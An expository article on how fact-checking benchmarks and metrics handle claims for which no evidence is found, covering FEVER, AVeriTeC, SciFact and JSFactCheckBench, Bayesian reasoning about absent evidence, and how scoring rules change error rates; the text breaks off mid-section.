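# Scoring generated claims for which no evidence can be found

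## What it means when a checker finds no evidence

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text in which some statements are false. Researchers measure how much of the text is false using automatic fact-checkers, which split it into single statements and search for evidence on each one. The evidence supports some statements and contradicts others. For many of the rest, the search finds no evidence that settles whether they are true, so researchers have to decide how to count them in the error rate. For one set of claims that human annotators labelled in 2026, the error rate is 14.4% under one counting rule and 46.5% under another, using the same labels.

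Philosophers have long argued over whether failing to find something is evidence that it does not exist, and database designers in the 1970s had to decide what a program should answer when a record is missing. Both discussions apply to fact-checking. How much someone can conclude from not finding a name in a register depends on how complete the register is.

### How a checker works

A typical checker splits the text into claims, searches for evidence on each claim, judges the claim against whatever the search returned, and adds up the verdicts.

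*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a splitter that works sentence by sentence. A language model checks whether each sentence contains anything verifiable and rewrites mixed sentences to keep only the verifiable part. Claimify then checks for ambiguity and drops any sentence whose meaning a group of readers would probably not agree on. For example, a checker can't use "They will update the policy next year" unless the surrounding text shows who "they" are. Claimify turns the remaining sentences into a list of claims that readers can understand without the surrounding text.

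The way a text is split into claims affects its score, because splitting has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson note that a sentence about a plastic bag ban in California and New York contains a claim about each state, but also the claim that California exists. A splitter that goes that far adds trivially true claims to the total and lowers the error rate. Splitting can also remove context. Their example is a sentence about John Smith arguing for government regulation in a podcast on electric vehicles. If the splitter keeps only "John Smith supports government regulations", a search may find that he opposes regulation in health care, and the checker will then mark the claim false even though the original sentence was accurate.

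The search stage turns each claim into one or more queries and runs them against a knowledge source, the text used as evidence, such as Wikipedia, the open web or a database of publications. It then sends a handful of passages to the judge, usually another language model, which returns a verdict of supported, refuted, or not enough information (NEI). FEVER, a 2018 dataset of claims about Wikipedia, uses "not enough info" as its third label, and other projects use "inconclusive", "insufficient" or "undecidable". The last stage, aggregation, turns the verdicts into a number.

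### Uncheckable claims and undecided claims

Some statements get no verdict because no evidence could support or refute them. Suppose a model writes a short biography of an obscure engineer and calls her a gifted teacher. That claim is uncheckable, as are advice, fiction and statements too vague to test. If the biography also says that she won a certain medal in 1962, that claim is checkable because a list of winners would settle it, even if the checker doesn't have the list. A checkable claim is undecided when the checker can neither support nor refute it with the evidence it has.

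In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had people separate claims that cannot be checked from claims that the available evidence does not settle. Their benchmark, JSFactCheckBench, holds 1,913 claims taken from language models' answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Three annotators examined each claim using up to ten web pages. They used the label Unevaluable for value judgements, hypotheticals, remarks by the model about its own abilities, and comparisons without a standard. The guidelines give the example that the Japanese government allocates a large budget to scholarships for international students, which would become checkable if "large" were replaced with a figure of 22.2 billion yen. An example of NotEnoughInfo is the claim that Ohtani, the baseball player, was born at 21:03 on July 5, 1994, which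 is definite but which the pages might not settle.

People don't always agree on which statements can be checked. Metropolitansky and Larson had three annotators sort 6,490 sentences by whether they contained a factual claim. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement, the annotators reached 0.44 in the first practice round and 0.72 after they had discussed their differences. JSFactCheckBench labels a claim Unevaluable only if all three annotators chose that label. If two chose Unevaluable and the third chose NotEnoughInfo, the benchmark labels the claim NotEnoughInfo, so some claims with that label may be statements that most annotators thought nobody could check.

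### Why a checkable claim stays undecided

The claim may be false even if no one has written anything that contradicts it. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, note that misinformation tends to appear when credible information is scarce, so the evidence needed to refute it may not exist yet. They found that, for most claims, researchers had defined automatic fact-checking in a way that ruled out refuting misinformation as professional fact-checkers do. Details that a language model invents are hard to refute for a similar reason. If it makes up a medal for the obscure engineer, no document will record that she did not win it.

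A checker can also find no evidence for a true claim. The evidence may never have been published, as with the minute of a birth or the terms of a private agreement, or it may be published somewhere the knowledge source leaves out. Niwa and colleagues excluded PDF files, because documents of dozens of pages would have taken the annotators too long, and pages that require a login or a payment. Their annotators could not have found a fact that appears only in a ministry's PDF report.

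Sometimes the source contains the evidence but the search misses it. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) followed known evidence from the source to the judge for 293 claims. The claims came from FEVER and its adversarial successor FEVER 2.0, which both use Wikipedia, and from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims with evidence from the web. For 128 of the Wikipedia claims, annotators had marked sentences that settle the claim. All of those sentences were in the 5.4 million pages that the checker searched, but a complete set reached the judge for only 109 claims.

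Evidence can also be partial. A company register that lists the engineer as a director partly supports the claim that she founded the firm, but doesn't establish it. In two of the cases Pavlíček and colleagues examined, two passages together supported a claim, but the judge marked each as partial support, and the claim ended up as NEI because no single passage was strong enough.

Their study also found that a checker can return NEI even when it has the evidence it needs. In one condition they replaced the full sources with tiny collections of annotated evidence, so that almost any search would succeed. The checker still returned NEI for 34 claims with a definite answer, and the judge had the complete evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of those 33 cases the judge did not reach a verdict, and in the other 18 an automatic rule overturned its verdict. One rule, meant for claims about what somebody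 said, was triggered by reporting verbs. It blocked a correct verdict on a claim about Nigeria's revenue going "to states" because it treated "states" as a verb.

The judge seems to have abstained on some claims because it required stronger proof than the annotators did. In four AVeriTeC cases, the evidence traced the claim to a satirical or fabricated news site. The reference label was "refuted", but the judge answered that the passages did not address the event itself. Models also differ in how often they abstain. When Pavlíček and colleagues gave identical passages to ten models, the models returned NEI for between 17 and 82 of the 215 claims that had a definite answer. They had not checked whether the passages were sufficient, so some of these abstentions may have been right, but that cannot explain the spread between models that read the same text. One model changed its verdict on 20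 of the 293 claims when it received identical requests a second time.

The share of undecided claims thus depends on the checker and its source as well as the text. The label doesn't show which of these left a claim undecided, so the most anyone can do is estimate the probability that the claim is false.

### When silence is evidence of falsehood

For claims of one kind, such as claims that a person won a particular prize, let c be the probability that the checker confirms a true claim and d the probability that it refutes a false one. The probability c is the knowledge source's coverage of claims of that kind. Assume for now that the checker's "supported" and "refuted" verdicts are always right. A true claim then comes back undecided with probability 1 − c, and a false one with probability 1 − d.

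Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability after an observation, is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is false divided by the probability that it is true. The revised odds equal the old odds times the ratio of how probable the observation is in the two cases:

odds of falsehood after finding nothing = odds before × (1 − d) / (1 − c)

If coverage is 0.95 and the checker never refutes anything (d = 0), the factor is 1/0.05, or 20. With coverage of 0.3, it is 1/0.7, or about 1.4. If one claim in ten was false to begin with, the odds that a claim is false start at 1 to 9. The table shows how an undecided verdict changes those odds.

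| Coverage c | Refutation probability d | Factor on the odds | Probability of falsehood, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 69% |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 2 | 18% |
| 0.30 | 0 | 1.4 | 14% |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 6% |

Finding no evidence counts against a claim only when c exceeds d. It carries no information if the two are equal, and it counts in the claim's favour if d is larger. High coverage alone does not make a lack of evidence count heavily against a claim. In the second row, the source would confirm nearly every true claim, but the checker would also catch nearly every false one, so a claim that is neither confirmed nor caught is only slightly suspicious.

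Whether c and d are close depends on the kind of claim. A person has only one birthplace, so a source that records it confirms the right answer and refutes every wrong one. As a result, c and d rise and fall together, and an empty search means little. A list of prize winners also confirms a true claim, but it can refute a false one only if the list is known to be complete. Without such a list, d stays near zero while c may be high, so an empty search can be strong evidence that the claim is false. The same applies to invented memberships and publications.

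Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, uses the same reasoning against the motto that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. If bear tracks in the snow are more likely when a bear has visited than when none has, finding no tracks must lower the probability of a visit. Stephens adds that one has to have looked for tracks and has to take account of everything one knows, such as that a friend in the cabin likes to cover them up. A person who never goes outside sees no tracks whether or not a bear came by. Similarly, if a fact-checker failed to run its query, its lack of evidence does not count against the claim.

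Stephens's example has only two outcomes, tracks or no tracks. A fact-checker has three, which is why the condition c > d appears. An undecided verdict means that the checker failed to confirm the claim, which counts against it, but also failed to refute it, which counts for it, and the formula gives the net effect. Stephens adds that a rise in probability does not by itself justify belief. For example, with coverage of 0.95 and no refutations, an undecided verdict raises a claim's chance of being false from 1% to only about 17%.

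If decided verdicts can be wrong, the factor is the probability that a false claim comes back undecided, divided by the same probability for a true claim. This formula holds for any mixture of searches missing pages and judges not reaching a verdict.

In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer argues that probability is not a full account, because scientists who study the deep past treat missing evidence as evidence even though they seldom thought they were likely to find any. Brewer suggests they do so because it gives them a framework for investigating auxiliary hypotheses. For a fact-checker, the comparable step would be to ask whether the source would have recorded the fact at all. This is sensible for an undecided claim, but it does not supply a number to put into an error rate, and when coverage is low the formula would yield only weak evidence anyway.

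### Closed worlds and open worlds

Database theory has names for the two extreme policies. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, gives the example of an airline's table of flights. If the table has no entry showing that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, a user concludes that the flight does not connect them. This is the closed-world assumption, which Reiter sums up as "everything that you don't know to be true may be assumed false". Under the open-world assumption, a user can't conclude anything from a missing entry, and can treat a claim as false only if its negation follows from what the database contains.

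The same paper gives an example with four teachers, a to d, and three students, A to C. The database records that a teaches A and B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. Under the closed-world assumption, the answer to "Who does not teach B?" is c and d. Under the open-world assumption, the answer is nobody, because the database contains no statement that any particular teacher does not teach B. To get the expected answer, one would have to enter the eight negative facts by hand, and in most databases negative facts far outnumber positive ones. The closed-world assumption is therefore more convenient, but Reiter says explicitly that it presumes total knowledge of the domain, so anyone unsure whether a teaches C could not use it.

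Reiter's rule adds the negation of every elementary fact that the database cannot prove. This can produce a contradiction. If a database contains only the statement that either a or b has some property, it can prove neither case, so the rule adds that both are false. (Reiter proves that this cannot happen in consistent Horn databases, whose clauses each contain at most one positive statement.) Fact-checkers can run into the same problem. If the only available obituary attributes a firm's founding to one of two sisters without specifying which, two generated texts might each name a different sister. Neither claim has support, but a scorer that counts both as false must be wrong about one of them.

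A closed world is a source with c = 1, so any claim missing from it is false. For most sources, c is below 1. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) treats closure as a matter of degree. A train timetable is nearly closed, so the train does not stop at a station missing from the list of stops. An inbox of replies to a picnic invitation closes gradually. If Smith has not written to decline, that means little before anyone has answered but a great deal once everyone else has. In an experiment, 72 students rated arguments that something was false because a source did not mention it, and their ratings varied with whether the source was a library catalogue, hospital notes, a newspaper archive or a timetable. The ratings measure what people find convincing rather than what is correct, though here the two seem to agree.

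A checker can use closed-world reasoning even if its designers didn't choose it. In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026) built 718 scientific claims from expert-maintained databases, each labelled as supported or refuted by the state of the field. On 406 claims from molecular biology, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 five retrieved abstracts per claim. Its verdicts agreed with the experts 52.2% of the time, and it returned too many refutations. Ai and colleagues attribute the excess to the model treating claims as refuted when a shallow search had found nothing in their favour, although it could have answered "uncertain". Five abstracts are likely to miss relevant evidence (low c), so finding no support in them is only weak evidence that a claim is false.

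JSFactCheckBench makes a deliberate exception for claims that something did not happen, and counts missing evidence as support for them. One example is the claim that the Japan Meteorological Agency has not announced that extreme heat will begin in April 2024. If the candidate pages did not mention such an announcement, annotators were to label the claim Supported without citing any page. The Bayesian formula can justify this. A false denial is easy to refute, since the announcement would be on the web, while a true one is rarely confirmed explicitly. So d exceeds c, and finding no evidence makes the claim more likely to be true. This reasoning depends on how likely ten pages from approved websites were to include the announcement if it had been made.

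### Four ways to score undecided claims

S, R and U are the numbers of checkable claims that are supported, refuted and undecided. In JSFactCheckBench, S is 929, R is 250 and U is 559, for a total of 1,738. This total excludes 175 claims that the annotators found Unevaluable.

| Rule | Formula | Result on JSFactCheckBench |
|---|---|---|
| Count undecided claims as errors | (R + U) / (S + R + U) | 46.5% |
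| Exclude undecided claims | R / (S + R) | 21.2% |
| Give undecided claims a weight w between 0 and 1 | (R + wU) / (S + R + U) | 30.5% for w = ½ |
| Report undecided claims separately | R / (S + R + U), with U / (S + R + U) beside it | 14.4% refuted, 32.2% undecided |

Many papers report the complements of these figures. The support rate, S / (S + R + U), counts undecided claims against the model and is 53.5% here. FActScore, a 2023 metric for generated biographies, works this way. Precision among decided claims, S / (S + R), excludes undecided claims and is 78.8%.

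Any single error rate depends on an assumption about how many of the undecided claims are false. Counting them as errors assumes that all of them are false, and giving them half weight assumes that half are. Excluding them gives the same figure as assuming that they are false exactly as often as decided claims, in this case 21.2% of the time. That assumption holds when c equals d and finding no evidence doesn't indicate whether a claim is true. It fails for invented prizes, where undecided claims are false more often than decided ones.

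Reporting undecided claims separately avoids guessing whether they are true and puts bounds on the error rate. The rate is 14.4% if none of the 559 undecided claims is false and 46.5% if all of them are. The true rate lies between these figures as long as the other verdicts are right, which becomes a concern when a model replaces the human annotators. Niwa and colleagues tested six models as judges. For one of them, LLM-jp-4, adding the original question and answer to the prompt raised the share of claims labelled Supported from 54% to 93%. Bounds computed from those verdicts would be narrow but useless. The figures from human annotators also don't describe current systems, since the answers came from older models such as GPT-3.5 and an early GPT-4, and the questions were chosen because misinformation about them had circulated.

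An outside estimate of coverage would narrow the interval. If the supported verdicts are right, the number of true claims is S/c, and the error rate is 1 − S / (c(S + R + U)). For JSFactCheckBench this gives 43.7% if c is 0.95, 33.2% if c is 0.8 and 23.6% if c is 0.7. Coverage cannot be below about 0.62, because the true claims and the 250 refuted ones would then exceed the total. Exclusion gives the right answer if c and d are both about 0.68. These cases cannot be distinguished from the labels alone, so someone would have to run the same procedure on claims already known to be true and count how many it confirms.

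For nearly every claim labelled NEI in the benchmark, annotators read candidate pages and could not settle the claim from them. They had 9.42 pages per claim on average, and only 2 of the 1,913 claims had none. But the search may have missed relevant pages, because a small language model wrote a single keyword query per claim and the candidates were at most ten results from a list of approved domains.

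The rule for combining the annotators' labels also shrinks the undecided group. If one annotator found a passage that supported or refuted a claim and the other two found none, the claim received the first annotator's label. This makes sense, since a passage that settles the matter is much stronger evidence than two failures to find it. A majority vote would have moved such claims into NEI and widened the gap between the bounds. However, the rule can turn one person's misreading into the official label. As a check, two further people relabelled 50 claims from the passages that the annotators had used, and all the label sets agreed on factuality for 94% of them. This tests how people read a passage once someone has found it, but it cannot reveal evidence that all three annotators missed.

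The scoring rule for undecided claims can reverse comparisons as well as change totals. Niwa and colleagues also recorded whether each claim directly answered the question (Main) or had no direct relation to it (Irrelevant). Of the 460 checkable Main claims, 70 were refuted and 140 undecided. Of the 136 Irrelevant ones, 8 were refuted and 74 undecided. With undecided claims excluded, the error rate is 21.9% for Main claims and 12.9% for Irrelevant ones, so the models seem more reliable on irrelevant points. With undecided claims counted as errors, the rates are 45.7% and 60.3%. If each undecided claim counts as a fraction of an error, and all checkable claims stay in the denominator, Irrelevant claims have the higher rate once that fraction exceeds about 0.39. The ranking of two language models could reverse in the same way if one of them wrote more about matters that the source does not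 cover.

Reporting abstentions separately is just as important when the checker itself is being tested. Ai and colleagues list each system's agreement with the experts next to its abstention rate. On 85 claims about excited states of atomic nuclei, the systems OpenScholar and FIRE agreed with the experts 2% and 8% of the time, respectively. Both do very badly by agreement alone, but OpenScholar abstained on 98% of the claims, whereas FIRE abstained on 12% and gave a wrong verdict on 80%, or about 68 claims. The experts judged only 8 of the 85 claims false, so FIRE must have declared around 60 true claims refuted.

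## FEVER and the "not enough info" label

Many fact verification datasets take their labels from FEVER (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a collection of 185,445 short claims that annotators checked against Wikipedia and labeled supported, refuted or not enough info (NEI). Thorne and colleagues avoided "true" and "false" because they did not consider Wikipedia the only source worth consulting. An NEI label therefore means that annotators found too little evidence in Wikipedia to support or refute the claim, so the claim could be either true or false.

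### Writing and labelling the claims

Fifty annotators worked on FEVER, half of them only on writing claims. Each writer received a random sentence from the introduction of a popular Wikipedia page, along with the first sentences of the pages it linked to. The writer used these to compose claims, each stating a single fact about the page's subject, and then altered them by paraphrasing them, negating them, replacing part of them with something similar or dissimilar, or making them more specific or more general. For example, "Barack Obama toured the UK" could become "Barack Obama visited France". Writers could draw on their own knowledge for these alterations, so an altered claim might be true, false or about something Wikipedia never mentions.

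In the labelling stage, annotators saw the claim but not the sentence it came from. Their screen showed the introduction of the page about the claim's subject and the introductions of the pages linked from it. They could add the introduction of any other Wikipedia page by pasting in the page's address. If they found sentences that settled the claim, they selected them as evidence.

FEVER defines an NEI claim as one that "could not be supported or refuted by any amount of information in Wikipedia", because it is too general or too specific. Annotators searched much less than this wording suggests. They could choose NEI after reaching the end of the page without finding evidence, and they did not have to open a minimum number of other pages. Thorne and colleagues advised them to spend no more than two or three minutes on a claim. The interface also showed only the introduction of each page,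 so annotators could easily miss a fact further down.

Annotators could separately flag claims that were too vague or ambiguous for any public information to settle. They flagged 6.63% of claims, which Thorne and colleagues removed. The NEI class therefore consists mainly of undecided claims, although annotators may have included some uncheckable ones as "too general".

| Set | Supported | Refuted | NEI |
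|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 80,035 | 29,775 | 35,639 |
| Development | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 |
| Test | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 |
| Reserved for a competition | 6,666 | 6,666 | 6,666 |

About a quarter of the training claims are labelled "not enough info". The labels are equally common in the other sets only because the organisers randomly discarded claims from the larger classes. Five annotators labelled each of 7,506 claims, and their agreement was 0.68, where 1 would be full agreement.

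Thorne and colleagues asked annotators to be cautious and not to use their own knowledge. The recommended label for the claim that Shakira is Canadian was NEI, even though Wikipedia describes her as a Colombian singer, because people can hold two citizenships. To mark the claim as refuted, annotators needed something more explicit, such as a statement that Canada had denied her citizenship.

The annotators later agreed on more rules of this kind with the organisers. A page that describes someone as an actor does not refute the claim that they were a lawyer, and a list of someone's films does not refute the claim that they appeared in another film. An annotator could refute a film role only if the person was born after the film's release or made their acting debut years after it. These rules make the refutation probability d low for occupations and film roles, so false claims about them tend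 to be labelled NEI.

Annotators did not always apply this caution. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (Bekoulis, Papagiannopoulou and Deligiannis, 2020) reproduces a FEVER claim that the superhero Rogue appears in Canadian comic books. Annotators labelled it refuted, citing a sentence that describes Rogue as a character in American comic books. A character can appear in both, so by the reasoning about Shakira the label should have been NEI.

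### Scoring an answer that has no evidence

A system earns a point for "supported" or "refuted" only if it returns the right label and at least one complete set of the evidence sentences that annotators selected. For "not enough info" (NEI), it needs only the right label. This is reasonable, because no sentence in Wikipedia shows that the rest of Wikipedia contains no evidence, but it makes NEI the easiest answer to get credit for.

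*The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) describes the 2018 competition, where the effect was visible. A program that answered NEI to every claim, without searching for evidence, would have scored 33.33%, since a third of the test claims had that label. The winning team scored 64.21%, but eight of the 23 teams scored below 33.33%, as did the organisers' baseline system, at 27.45%.

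The missing evidence also causes a problem in training, because a classifier learns from claims paired with evidence and annotators had selected none for NEI claims. In the original FEVER paper, Thorne and colleagues tried two substitutes, pairing each NEI claim with either a random sentence from Wikipedia or a sentence from the page their search system ranked closest to the claim. The table gives the accuracy of their better classifier on the development set.

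| Evidence paired with NEI claims | Classifier given annotated evidence | Full system, label only | Full system, label and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sentence | 88.00% | 50.37% | 23.53% |
| Sentence from the nearest page | 80.82% | 52.09% | 32.57% |

Training on random sentences gave the better result when the classifier received the annotated evidence for supported and refuted claims. A random sentence usually has nothing to do with the claim, so the classifier could recognise NEI by the change of subject. In the full system, the evidence came from a search, which returned sentences related to the claim even when they did not settle it. The classifier trained on random sentences often mistook these for support or refutation.

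### Evidence that the annotators missed

To estimate how much evidence the annotators had missed, Thorne and colleagues gave 1% of the data to expert annotators, who searched all of Wikipedia, with no suggested time limit, for every sentence that could serve as evidence. The regular annotators had found 72.36% of what the experts found. Much of the shortfall is harmless. For the claim that Akshay Kumar is an actor, an expert added 34 sentences, most from his list of films, when one would have been enough.

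A missed sentence is more likely to make an NEI label wrong than either of the other two labels. An annotator who has found one sentence that supports a claim can overlook a second and still label the claim correctly, but overlooking a single sentence can make an NEI label wrong. A system that finds that sentence and answers "supported" is then marked wrong, while a system that overlooks it gets full credit, so better search can lower a system's score on this class.

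After the 2018 competition, the organisers used the entries to look for overlooked evidence. At least one system had failed on 18,846 of the 19,998 test claims. Volunteers from the teams and three organisers reviewed a sample of these claims and the sentences that the systems had returned for them. The sampling favoured claims that many systems got wrong and sentences from the highest-scoring systems. When Thorne and colleagues wrote their report, the reviewers had covered 618 claims. They had found 308 new sets of evidence for claims already labelled supported or refuted. Only 3 claims with those labels were mislabelled, but 87 NEI claims needed a new label, 44 as supported and 43 as refuted.

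These figures don't show the error rate of the NEI class as a whole, because the sample was weighted towards difficult claims and the report doesn't include the number of NEI claims among the 618. Still, about half of the relabelled claims were refuted, compared with 27% of the decided claims in the training set. If the same were true of undecided claims in general, leaving them out of an error rate would make the rate too low. However, 87 is a small number of claims, and claims that many systems get wrong may be false unusually often.

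### What the third label means in other datasets

Datasets that borrowed the "not enough info" (NEI) label did not always keep its meaning. *Scientific Fact-Checking* (Vladika and Matthes, 2023) describes two senses, including the one used in SciFact, a dataset of 1,409 biomedical claims. In SciFact, NEI means that none of the candidate abstracts contains suitable evidence. Systems search only about 5,000 abstracts, so a finding well established elsewhere could still be labeled NEI.

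In other scientific datasets, the label means that relevant evidence states or implies that not enough is known. Suppose a review of clinical trials concludes that nobody can yet tell whether a supplement prevents colds. The claim that the supplement prevents colds would be NEI in this sense, and a checker could cite the review. If the review is right, only new research can settle that claim, whereas searching a larger collection might settle a SciFact claim labeled NEI.

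AVeriTeC, which Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023), in *AVeriTeC*, introduced, covers both cases with one label and adds another for conflicting evidence. It contains 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. Annotators recorded the evidence as questions and answers, using web pages that were meant to predate the claim. The four labels are:

- **Supported:** the evidence presented supports the claim.
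- **Refuted:** the evidence presented contradicts it.
- **Not enough evidence:** the evidence argues that suitable evidence cannot be found, or leaves some part of the claim neither supported nor refuted.
- **Conflicting evidence/cherry-picking:** sources disagree, or the claim is technically true but misleading. One example is "Alice has never lost an election" when Alice has only ever run unopposed.

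FEVER has only three labels, and none of them is for conflicting evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues let their checker return "conflicting evidence" and converted that verdict to NEI on FEVER. An NEI verdict there can therefore mean either that the checker found conflicting evidence or that it found too little.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues note that many fact-checking organisations rate a claim false if no evidence supports it. They asked annotators to label such claims "not enough evidence" instead, but allowed "refuted" if the evidence showed that the claim was unlikely. Annotators who were still in doubt were to choose "not enough evidence".

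One of their examples is the claim that Kenya's Covid-19 curfew was its first nationwide curfew since independence. A search finds no earlier curfew, but records of one might not be online, so the label is "not enough evidence". Another claim is that the Indian government has announced an internet shutdown to prevent panic about the coronavirus. If an annotator could find the government body's other announcements but not this one, the claim would be refuted. But the official channels did not publish in English, so the annotator could have missed an untranslated announcement.

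To check a claim that India's central bank had banned 2,000-rupee notes, an annotator first established that the bank posts all its official communications on its website, then looked there for the announcement. Similarly, before refuting a claim that somebody said something, annotators should show that other statements by that person are easy to find, if possible on the same topic.

Under these instructions, annotators in effect estimate coverage and refute a claim after a failed search only if coverage is high. FEVER's annotators could refute a claim only with sentences they had found, so they could not treat a failed search as grounds for refuting it.

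Schlichtkrull and colleagues also use the claim about Shakira as an example, but they allow annotators to label it refuted. Sources usually describe her as Colombian and show that she was born in Colombia, holds Colombian citizenship and lives in Spain. So much has been written about her that a connection to Canada would almost certainly have turned up. The table also shows the labels that would follow from the two scientific definitions.

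| Definition | When the third label applies | Label for "Shakira is Canadian" |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Nothing in Wikipedia settles the claim | Not enough info |
| SciFact | No candidate abstract has suitable evidence | Not enough info, unless an abstract happens to discuss her citizenship |
| Evidence itself leaves the question open | A relevant source says or implies that too little is known | Not enough info only if a source calls her citizenship uncertain |
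| AVeriTeC | The search leaves real doubt | Refuted |

The choice of label affects error rates. If a language model wrote that Shakira is Canadian, AVeriTeC's label would count as an error under every scoring rule. With FEVER's label, a scorer that excluded undecided claims would leave the claim out of the calculation. The claims left undecided in AVeriTeC should also be less suspicious on average than those in FEVER, since annotators could already have labeled the most improbable ones "refuted".

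The "not enough evidence" label is rare in AVeriTeC, at 9.2% of the training claims and 6.2% of the original test claims. In the benchmark of language models' answers by Niwa and colleagues, annotators left about a third of the checkable claims undecided. AVeriTeC's share is probably lower partly because its claims come from published fact-checks, which journalists are more likely to write when they have found something. Schlichtkrull and colleagues had a second annotator judge each claim from the recorded questions and answers alone. If the two annotators disagreed, new annotators repeated both steps, and the claim was dropped if they disagreed again. This may have removed some borderline cases between "refuted" and "not enough evidence".

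### How systems do on undecided claims

Systems do worst on this class when they have to find their own evidence. The AVeriTeC baseline of 2023 reached an F1 score of 0.59 on "not enough evidence" when it was given the annotators' questions and answers as evidence, but only 0.16 when it searched for evidence itself. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a system finds most claims of a class and rarely gives other claims that label.)

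More recent language models still sometimes give a definite verdict when they should not, even if given the annotators' evidence. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested a panel of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini) that decided by majority vote. On the 35 "not enough evidence" claims in AVeriTeC's development set, the panel chose the right label 24 times and "conflicting" 5 times. It declared the other 6 claims (17%) supported or refuted, though with so few claims the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 33%.

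Xu then tested four newer models one at a time: GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, gpt-oss-120b and Mistral Small 4. They gave a definite verdict on 21% to 48% of the claims with conflicting evidence. Each model's rate was 1 to 21 percentage points lower on the claims without enough evidence. Xu had switched off or minimised the models' reasoning, so they might do better with more reasoning. Xu mentions, but did not test, the possibility that models give these verdicts because ordinary accuracy scores treat an admission of ignorance the same as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing.

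*The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) reports on the second AVeriTeC competition, which tested complete systems on 1,000 new claims. Each of the seven entries had to run open-weight models on a single graphics card and average no more than a minute per claim. The winner scored 33.17%. According to *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), no entry scored above 0.1 on either the "not enough evidence" or the "conflicting" class.

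The scoring gave entrants little reason to work on these classes. Only 4.2% of the test claims were labelled "not enough evidence" and 1.7% "conflicting", whereas 71.9% were refuted. A system that never answered "not enough evidence" would therefore have lost at most 4.2 points, while in FEVER a system could score 33% by always giving the undecided answer. AVeriTeC, unlike FEVER, also requires evidence for every label, so "not enough evidence" earned a point only if the system's evidence covered enough of what the annotators had recorded.

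Training can help, but the improvement does not always carry over to other datasets. *OpenFC*, a 2026 system that learns through reinforcement learning how to search and reach verdicts, improved F1 on all four AVeriTeC labels over the same model before training. But its performance on NEI fell on Climate-FEVER, a dataset of climate change claims checked against Wikipedia. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) found that about 30% of a sample of errors on Climate-FEVER involved the NEI class, with models labeling NEI claims as "refuted" and refuted claims as NEI. On SciFact, the search sometimes found the right abstract but not the sentence that settled the claim, and the model answered NEI. That answer was sensible given the text the model received, but it counted as an error. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026) describes insufficient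 and conflicting evidence as intrinsically hard to model when claims combine text and images.

On FEVER and FEVER 2.0, accuracy on NEI claims depends heavily on what the search returns. Pavlíček and colleagues tested a 9-billion-parameter model on 65 NEI claims from the two datasets. When it searched tiny collections of annotated evidence, it labelled 49 of them correctly. It got 38 of 39 right when the collections held nothing on the subject, but only 11 of 26 when they held sentences that annotators had selected for a related claim. This resembles the 2018 result, in which a classifier could easily recognise NEI claims when it was given unrelated sentences but not when it was given related ones.

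When the same model searched the full Wikipedia collection, it labelled only 14 of the 65 NEI claims correctly. Of its 51 errors, 48 were definite verdicts and three were technical failures. It labelled 101 of the 128 supported and refuted claims correctly in both conditions. The pattern held on claims the researchers had not used before, where the model was right on 13 of 72 NEI claims from FEVER and 54 of 166 from FEVER 2.0. An agent that chose its own searches got 24 and 66 right, but needed almost nine model calls per claim.

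Some of the 48 definite verdicts may be correct, because the model could have found passages that the annotators missed in their two or three minutes, but it seems unlikely that most are. Thorne and colleagues checked 227 examples from all three classes themselves and found only 4 wrong labels, although they used the same cautious guidelines. Pavlíček and colleagues did not examine the passages behind the 48 verdicts, so we don't know how many of them expose a wrong label.

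## Whether verifiers learn to recognise insufficient evidence

A verifier, the judge in a fact-checker, can answer "not enough info" (NEI) without assessing the evidence. If every NEI example in its training data has an empty evidence field, it can label them all correctly by detecting the empty field, without learning anything about the related but inconclusive passages that a search often returns.

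Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) measured how much this matters in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*. They took claims and their labels from SciFact, a biomedical dataset, and changed only the evidence attached to the NEI examples. One claim is "Removal of H3K9me3 improves reprogramming efficiency in human somatic cell nuclear transfer experiments". (H3K9me3 is a chemical mark on the proteins that package DNA, and nuclear transfer is used in cloning.) The last example in the table comes from the study, and the others are illustrations.

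| Evidence attached to the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Placeholder | An empty field or a fixed "no evidence" marker |
| Unrelated passage | An abstract about cholesterol and blood vessels |
| Passage from a predictable position | The opening sentence of an abstract, which gives only background |
| Close keyword match | An abstract on nuclear transfer in human cells that never mentions H3K9me3 |
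| Non-supporting text from a cited paper | Part of a paper cited for the claim that doesn't report the result |
| Sentence from the document that settles the claim | "Aberrant epigenetic reprogramming can cause developmental defects in somatic cell nuclear transfer embryos" |

### Training on one kind of evidence and testing on another

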